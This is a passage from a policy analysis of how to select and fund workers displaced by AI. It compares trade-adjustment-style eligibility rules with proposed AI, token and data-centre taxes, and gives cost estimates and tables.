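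Hyman's $50,000 estimate for TAA gives some support to this view, since training courses can also help people who didn't lose their jobs to imports. A retrained waitress might gain as much as a retrained machinist. But when the budget is limited, giving one person a place on a course leaves fewer places for others.

### Should AI get a scheme of its own?

One argument for singling out AI is that the people it displaces may lose more than other laid-off workers. A bookkeeper replaced by software may find that every other firm in town has bought the same software, while a waitress whose restaurant closes can apply to another nearby. The Century Foundation makes this point about technology, trade and major policy changes, all of which can leave workers unlikely to find another job in the same industry and occupation.

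This is plausible, but it isn't true of everyone AI might displace. The study of 300 occupations found that most workers in the most exposed jobs were better able to cope with changing jobs than the typical American worker. A well-paid programmer with savings may recover faster than the waitress, even if the programmer's occupation is shrinking.

Workers displaced by AI may also have a clear claim on the people who gain from it, such as consumers who pay lower prices, as the Century Foundation argued in its earlier plan. The government is less clearly responsible for these workers' losses than it was for losses from trade. But some uses of AI, such as self-driving vehicles, may need official permission, and granting it would be fairly similar to cutting a tariff.

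The familiar opposing argument is about fairness. The Progressive Policy Institute asked whether a displaced clothing worker really deserves more than a displaced waitress. Suppose a law firm replaces a paralegal who earned $70,000 with AI, and in the same month a nearby café lets go a waitress who earned $28,000. A scheme only for workers displaced by AI would give the paralegal income support and a free course, while the waitress would get only ordinary unemployment insurance, if she qualified.

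AI may even be the reason the waitress lost her job. If the offices around the café employ fewer people because of AI, the café sells fewer lunches. A petition from the café's staff probably would not show that, and a list of occupations that AI can do would not include waiting tables.

The fairness objection is stronger than either argument for singling out AI. If the people who gain from AI owe something, that is a good reason to tax them, but the government could spend the money on everyone who loses a job. If the aim is to help those with the largest losses, officials can measure the losses directly from wage records, which show how long someone worked for an employer and how much less they earn in their next job. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* similarly favours reducing the harm of losing a job "for any reason".

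General support can't easily provide training and advice that fit a particular change. Equitable Growth makes a broader version of this point in the title of another paper, *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. A bookkeeper whose occupation is disappearing needs to know which other jobs use the same skills and are likely to last, while a worker laid off in a short recession may need only enough money to wait for the next opening. So a worker's occupation helps in choosing services, even if it is a poor measure of what they deserve.

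General support would also have to cover many more people. Between 2015 and 2017, three million Americans lost jobs they had held for more than three years, according to the Century Foundation. TAA certified 439,000 workers over the same period. Extending TAA's full benefits to all three million would have covered nearly seven times as many people, not counting those who lost jobs they had held for three years or less.

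### Gaming and appeals

Every eligibility rule gives someone a reason to manipulate the facts. If eligibility depended on a list of occupations, an employer could change a departing worker's title from "office assistant" to "data-entry clerk", or a worker could ask to move into a listed job shortly before a layoff. Requiring six months in the occupation would prevent workers from qualifying through a late transfer. It would also make false titles harder to use, because older payroll records and tax documents would show the previous title.

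If workers can qualify without showing that AI caused their job loss, no one has a reason to blame AI falsely. But people may still arrange to be laid off if the benefits are generous enough, as happened with the redwood payments. Paying no more than ordinary unemployment benefits would greatly reduce that temptation.

The rules would also lead to different appeals. In the 100,000-worker example, the petition rule refuses 6,500 workers, each of whom could argue about the cause of the layoff. The list excludes 64,000 people, but most of them would have little to appeal because they couldn't dispute what their occupation was. A nurse, for example, could only argue that nursing should be on the list.

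Challenges to the list itself would come from unions, professional bodies and states. A fixed comment period and a yearly revision would let them be heard without delaying anyone's payments. An occupation the board wrongly left out might have to wait until the next revision, so the board should also be able to add occupations quickly after a sudden wave of layoffs.

Employers should have no right to contest a worker's place on the list. They would have little reason to do so if the government paid for the benefits. If Congress charged each firm for its own former workers' benefits, firms would have the same reason to fight claims that coal companies have to fight black lung claims.

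### People who were never laid off

All three rules in the example start with a layoff, so they miss freelancers who lose their clients and graduates who can't find a first job.

A freelance translator whose income falls from $50,000 to $20,000 as clients switch to AI has no employer to name in a petition and no layoff date. A list of eligible occupations could include translators, but officials would need other evidence of her loss, such as a drop of at least 40 percent in the income on her tax return. But tax records wouldn't show whether her income fell because she chose to work less. Requiring claimants to look for work or take a course would discourage some, but not all, false claims.

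Wyden's jobseeker's allowance would cover gig workers without requiring proof that AI displaced them. The Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Bennet, Beyer Introduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment Insurance* (2023) describes his earlier proposal for a similar, permanent benefit for the self-employed. Warner's draft could also cover the translator, because it gives priority to people whose earnings or opportunities have materially declined.

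Graduates are harder to fit into any scheme designed around a lost job. Warner's bill deals with them most directly, by counting students as workers and giving priority to recent graduates. The PREPARE Act's study would consider jobseekers affected by AI as well as people who had lost jobs.

A list of eligible occupations is little use for people who haven't yet had a job. The government could list fields of study instead, but a computer science graduate might have become a teacher even without AI. A simpler rule would offer paid training or a hiring subsidy to anyone who had left education within the past two years and had been looking for work for six months. This would include many people whom AI hadn't affected, but a young person who has searched for six months probably needs the help whatever the reason.

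### General support with extra help by presumption

In the two-part design that Leibenluft prefers, presumptive eligibility could decide who received the supplement on top of the general minimum.

Suppose that in the 100,000-worker example the general improvement is worth $5,000 a person and the supplement another $10,000. The 36,000 people from listed occupations would get both.

| Design | Total cost | What the 4,000 people missed by the list receive |
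|---|---|---|
| Full $15,000 for listed occupations only | $540 million | Nothing |
| $5,000 for all, plus $10,000 for listed occupations | $860 million | $5,000 each |
| Full $15,000 for all | $1.5 billion | $15,000 each |

The mixed design costs considerably more than the list alone, but being on the list matters less. Someone the board overlooks loses only part of the help, and the waitress gets something too. That should reduce the pressure to change job titles or fight over the list.

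Congress could keep petitions as a backup for people in unlisted jobs. If the earlier rates still applied, petitions would bring in another 1,500 people displaced by AI and 3,000 others. That is a modest gain for a lot of investigation, so it would be sensible to limit petitions to large layoffs, where one decision covers many people. A group could qualify without an investigation if the employer stated that AI was a reason for the layoffs.

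The supplement should consist mainly of help that people want only if they need it, such as training, career advice and assistance with moving. Leibenluft's remaining principle is agency, meaning that workers should have a real say in what they do next. He warns against simply handing out large training vouchers, because poorly regulated for-profit colleges have a long record of bad results. He prefers advisers who can explain the choices, and points to the "automation funds" that unions and employers set up in the 1960s. At the meatpacker Armour, managers, union representatives and outside experts ran the fund together and improved its mix of retraining and relocation help after a difficult start.

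Wyden's bill already has roughly this structure, with better unemployment insurance for most people and Transition Wages for those displaced by technology. A list of occupations would be a reasonable way to decide who gets Transition Wages. If the bill required each worker to prove that technology had caused the layoff, it would recreate TAA's main problem for the people it is most meant to help.

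## Who would pay, and how much would it cost?

Giving 100,000 displaced workers the right to TAA's main benefits would probably cost between $0.7 billion and $1.6 billion. It would cost $3.6 billion if everyone took both training and income support, but many would not use the benefits. Taxpayers in general paid for TAA, while most proposals for AI would charge AI companies, data centres or employers. A tax on AI companies would avoid arguments about why each worker lost a job, but some proposed taxes might raise little money in the years when layoffs were highest.

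### How Congress paid for TAA

Congress funded TAA each year from general federal revenue. The U.S. Department of Labor forecast how much income support and wage insurance workers would claim, based partly on expected growth and unemployment. If the forecast was too low, the department could ask for enough extra money to pay everyone who qualified.

The 2015 law capped training money at $450 million a year. If the year's appropriation ran short, the Department could take more from a federal account that supports unemployment insurance, but only up to the cap. States that wanted extra money had to justify their requests in writing, and the Department decided each one separately.

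At an average of $13,000 per worker, $450 million would pay to train about 34,600 workers, even if states spent nothing on advisers. If 50,000 workers wanted to train, states would have to turn away more than 15,000 or spend only $9,000 on each. Income support had no ceiling of its own, but the training ceiling could still limit it because workers could draw most of it only while in training.

The ceiling on training funds did not rise automatically with layoffs. It was $220 million when the recession began in December 2007, and Congress did not raise it to $575 million until February 2009. But a higher ceiling alone would not have fixed the shortages of the mid-2000s, when some states ran out of training money while others spent almost none of theirs.

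The Trade Act of 1974 set up a trust fund to pay for TAA from customs duties, so revenue from imports would have helped pay for the harm they caused. The government never put the fund into effect. Customs duties might have been an unreliable source of money anyway, because cutting them can reduce revenue just as more workers need help. For example, a country that imports $100 billion of goods at an average duty of 10 percent collects $10 billion. If it halves the duty and imports grow by 30 percent, it collects only $6.5 billion.

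### Taxes on AI companies and data centres

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed an AI Horizon Fund in his 2025 plan, *AI for America*. He complained that earlier programmes for workers hurt by trade were often underfunded, a criticism that applied more to TAA's training than to its income support. The plan suggested several ways to charge the largest AI companies, including for their use of power, water and land.

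Kelly's bill followed in September 2026. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), it would tax digital advertising revenue, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms. The fund would start with $30 billion from Congress and repay it over time. It would support training, small businesses and unemployment benefits of at least 75 percent of a worker's previous wage for 26 weeks. Kelly's office did not immediately tell Roll Call how much the taxes would raise.

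Representative Greg Casar and two other House Democrats would make AI providers pay either 2 percent of the value of the tokens their systems process or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services, whichever is higher (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). A token is a small unit of data, such as a word. Both rates would increase if unemployment rose above 5 percent.

Having two bases makes the tax harder to avoid. A company that sells $1 billion of AI services would owe $30 million on its revenue. A company that gave AI away inside another product might have no AI revenue, but it would still owe $10 million if its tokens were worth $500 million. But someone would have to value those tokens. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, head of the think tank American Action Forum, questions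 whether governments can even identify a single token or robot. Litigation over the meaning of "article" in TAA lasted years, and an AI tax could lead to similar cases.

The table also includes proposals that Leddy describes in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* and state bills from MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*.

| Proposal | What it would tax | Status |
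|---|---|---|
| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Digital advertising, AI use and AI firms' excess profits | Senate bill with no co-sponsors in September 2026 |
| Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act | 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue, rising with unemployment | Referred to House committees in August 2026 |
| Warner's National Workforce Transition Fund | Nothing new, but it would end a tax break for AI data centres | Draft Senate bill |
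| Wyden's data-centre plan | Operators' gross receipts, and an end to several tax breaks | White paper, August 2026 |
| Salinas's data-centre bill | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year | House bill, August 2026 |
| Sanders's sovereign wealth fund | Half the stock of large AI companies, once | Senate bill with no co-sponsors in September 2026 |
| Mississippi HB 1810 | Up to $10,000 for each job an employer replaces with AI | Made little progress in 2026 |
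| New York A 3719 | Employers who displace workers with AI | Made little progress in 2026 |

Some of these proposals would not help displaced workers directly. Casar would create jobs in fields such as child care and construction, while Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, would pay for things like affordable housing and protecting public lands. Bernie Sanders would use his fund partly to pay dividends to the public.

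### Why Warner's fund could run dry

Under a federal tax rule called bonus depreciation, businesses can deduct the full cost of some equipment from their taxable income in the year they start using it. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill would end bonus depreciation for AI data centres. Each year, the Treasury would transfer to the fund the extra tax this change had raised over the previous 12 months.

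Companies would still deduct the full cost, but over several years. Suppose a profitable company buys $1 billion of servers every year and pays tax at 21 percent. Assume for simplicity that, without bonus depreciation, it deducts a fifth of each purchase each year for five years.

| Year | Deduction with bonus depreciation | Deduction without it | Extra tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $200 million | $168 million |
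| 2 | $1 billion | $400 million | $126 million |
| 3 | $1 billion | $600 million | $84 million |
| 4 | $1 billion | $800 million | $42 million |
| 5 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |

By the fifth year, the company is deducting as much as it would have under the old rule, because it is still writing off earlier purchases. The Tax Foundation, which opposes the change, says that altering the timing of deductions does not raise long-run revenue. The change may still raise a lot of revenue for a few years, especially if companies keep buying more equipment each year.

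A slump would be the worst case for the fund. If the company bought no servers in the third year, it would still deduct $400 million for its earlier purchases and pay $84 million less tax than under the old rule. The fund would presumably receive nothing for that year. Companies might well stop building data centres in a recession, just when more people needed the fund.

Ending the tax break would be a poor way to pay for a permanent programme, though it may be good policy for other reasons. Leddy quotes Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who argues that companies would build the data centres without subsidies.

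### Charging employers for each lost job

A charge for each displaced job is appealing because the firm that saves money by replacing workers helps pay for the consequences, but it also gives the firm a reason to deny that AI replaced anyone.

The support company that cut 250 jobs, 90 or 100 of them because of AI, would owe $900,000 or $1 million at Mississippi's maximum of $10,000 a job. The $100,000 difference would be enough to pay a lawyer to contest the ten disputed jobs. The company could save far more by saying that falling demand, not AI, caused all the cuts. No employer had ticked New York's box about automation by early 2026, even though ticking it cost nothing.

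Using the same finding to decide whether workers received benefits would be worse still. The company would owe more tax each time it admitted that AI had replaced someone, so it would have a financial reason to withhold the evidence its former staff needed to qualify.

Under Casar's tax, if the company spent $2 million a year on its AI system, the software supplier would owe 3 percent of that, or $60,000, and might pass some of it on in the price. The tax would be the same whether the company laid off 250 people or nobody. Officials could calculate it from invoices and would not need to know why anyone had lost a job.

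The disadvantage is that a firm using AI without dismissing anyone would pay as much as one that replaced half its staff. The tax would also do little to discourage layoffs. In an article for The American Prospect, Casar points out that a firm saves on payroll taxes when it automates a job. The employer's share of the main payroll taxes on a $50,000 salary is $3,825 a year, while a 3 percent tax on $10,000 of software is $300.

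If benefits still depended on the cause of a layoff, taxing AI providers would not stop employers from blaming AI to help departing staff qualify. A broad tax, paired with either a published list of eligible occupations or no test of cause, would remove employers' reasons to deny or invent AI's role.

Lawmakers could also tax every layoff, whatever the cause, an option included in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026). State unemployment insurance already does something similar, since employers whose former workers claim more benefits generally pay higher rates. Taxing every layoff would avoid disputes over whether AI caused a layoff, but a restaurant that lost its customers in a recession would pay on the same basis as a profitable firm that automated its call centre.

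New Jersey's proposal would instead give employers a tax credit of up to $750,000 if they adopted AI and kept the same number of staff. Some of that money would go to firms that had no plans to cut jobs. The bill would also set up an AI Displacement Account and give people displaced by AI another 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, so someone would still have to decide who qualified.

### What the benefits would cost

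The best available averages, from the U.S. Department of Labor, are $13,000 per worker for TAA training and $23,000 for income support. Providing both to a worker would therefore cost $36,000, not counting administration, health coverage or advice.

In the earlier example of 100,000 laid-off workers, petitions made 11,500 people eligible, a list of occupations 36,000, and having no test all 100,000. Most of them would not use every benefit. In the mid-2000s about 49 percent of certified workers drew income support and 33 percent entered training. At those rates, the average cost per eligible worker would be:

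(0.49 × $23,000) + (0.33 × $13,000) = $15,560

Even that estimate may be too high. TAA's appropriation for 2019 was $741 million, and the Department says the programme certified more than 100,000 workers a year. That is at most about $7,400 per certified worker, roughly half the estimate. Fewer people probably used the benefits than in the mid-2000s.

| Eligible workers in a year | Everyone uses both benefits | Take-up as in the mid-2000s | $7,400 per worker, as in 2019 |
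|---|---|---|---|
| 11,500 | $414 million | $179 million | $85 million |
| 36,000 | $1.3 billion | $560 million | $266 million |
| 100,000 | $3.6 billion | $1.6 billion | $740 million |
| 1 million | $36 billion | $15.6 billion | $7.4 billion |
| 3 million | $108 billion | $46.7 billion | $22.2 billion |

The two right-hand columns are more realistic for a small programme, but low take-up is partly a sign of failure. If every eligible worker heard about the help in time and could find a suitable course, the cost would be closer to that in the left-hand column.

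A large shock could also raise the cost per person. With fewer jobs available, people would draw income support for longer, and well-paid office workers would often qualify for their state's maximum benefit. At the 2019 maximums, 104 weeks of TAA's income support would total about $25,000 in Arizona and $83,000 in Massachusetts. The government might spend well over $36,000 on a laid-off Boston programmer who took a long course.

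Wage insurance would be much cheaper. TAA's version cost about $3,100 per eligible worker before counting any savings. At that rate, covering 100,000 people would cost roughly $310 million. But this estimate assumes that jobs are available, which is least likely in the cases in the bottom rows of the table.

The proposed taxes look adequate for a modest programme. Salinas's $1.76 billion would cover about 113,000 eligible workers if they took up benefits at the mid-2000s rate and Congress spent the money on them. Casar's 3 percent tax would need about $52 billion of AI revenue to cover 100,000 workers and $519 billion to cover a million, or less if unemployment had pushed up the tax rate. Mississippi's charge would raise at most $10,000 per displaced job, against an average cost of $15,560 per eligible worker, and only $2,000 if employers reported just one job in five.

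### Would the money arrive in time?

Revenue from a tax on profits might arrive years after the layoffs. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A tax on their excess profits would raise nothing until they became profitable, even if their products were already replacing workers. Some larger companies, including Alphabet and Microsoft, make big profits from AI infrastructure and products, so the revenue from Kelly's tax would depend heavily on which companies it covered.

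Casar argues that a tax on AI use would avoid this delay, because revenue would rise as firms used more AI, even before AI companies made a profit. Of the proposals so far, this one best matches revenue to job losses, though imperfectly. A firm might cut jobs in January because it expects to use AI in July. AI might also become so cheap that companies use more of it but spend less, which would reduce revenue from the tax.

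Raising the rate with unemployment would help, but unemployment can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. After a banking crisis, for example, AI companies would pay more even if they hadn't displaced anyone. A fixed rate has problems too. Choi and Connell (2026) argue in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* that any fixed policy is too fragile because nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or make them more productive. A tax that slows AI adoption may protect jobs in the first case but hold back wages and hiring in the second.

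AI could also reduce general revenue, which paid for TAA. According to Ramzanali, about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn in *The future of tax policy* that AI could shrink that tax base by reducing demand for workers. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings, whom Leddy quotes, doubt that a special AI tax would raise as much as its supporters hope. They would rather raise taxes on capital income generally.

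The federal government can borrow, so timing is a smaller problem for it than for the states. TAA never had to wait for revenue from a particular tax before paying income support. Kelly's $30 billion would likewise let his fund pay benefits without waiting for tax revenue. It would cover nearly two years of benefits if a million workers a year were eligible and take-up matched that of the mid-2000s. In practice it would run out sooner, because the fund would also have to pay for higher unemployment benefits and his other programmes.

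### Would a dedicated fund be harder to abolish?

Whether a fund pays workers reliably depends on the rules for spending its money. Kelly's 2025 plan called for mandatory spending outside the yearly appropriations process, so payments would continue unless Congress voted to stop them. Under Warner's bill, officials could spend money from the fund only if Congress also approved it in an appropriation act, so workers could receive nothing even if the fund was full. The airline workers' programme failed partly because Congress never appropriated money for its cash payments.

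Warner's bill would also end after five years, along with the tax change that paid for it. Between four and five years after the bill became law, the Secretary of Labor would have to report on whether to extend the programme, so the report could arrive as late as the day the fund closed.

A special tax also creates opponents. Nobody paid a separate tax for TAA, so no industry stood to gain much from abolishing it. AI companies would have a reason to lobby against the Horizon Fund every year. Its users, like TAA's, might be too few and scattered to defend it. Unemployment insurance has survived similar opposition from employers, but it covers most of the workforce.

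Sanders's dividends would give far more people a reason to defend his fund, including people who never lost a job. But they would also use money that could go to displaced workers. Paying $100 a year to each of 250 million adults would take $25 billion, more than enough to cover a million displaced workers if they claimed aid at the mid-2000s rate.
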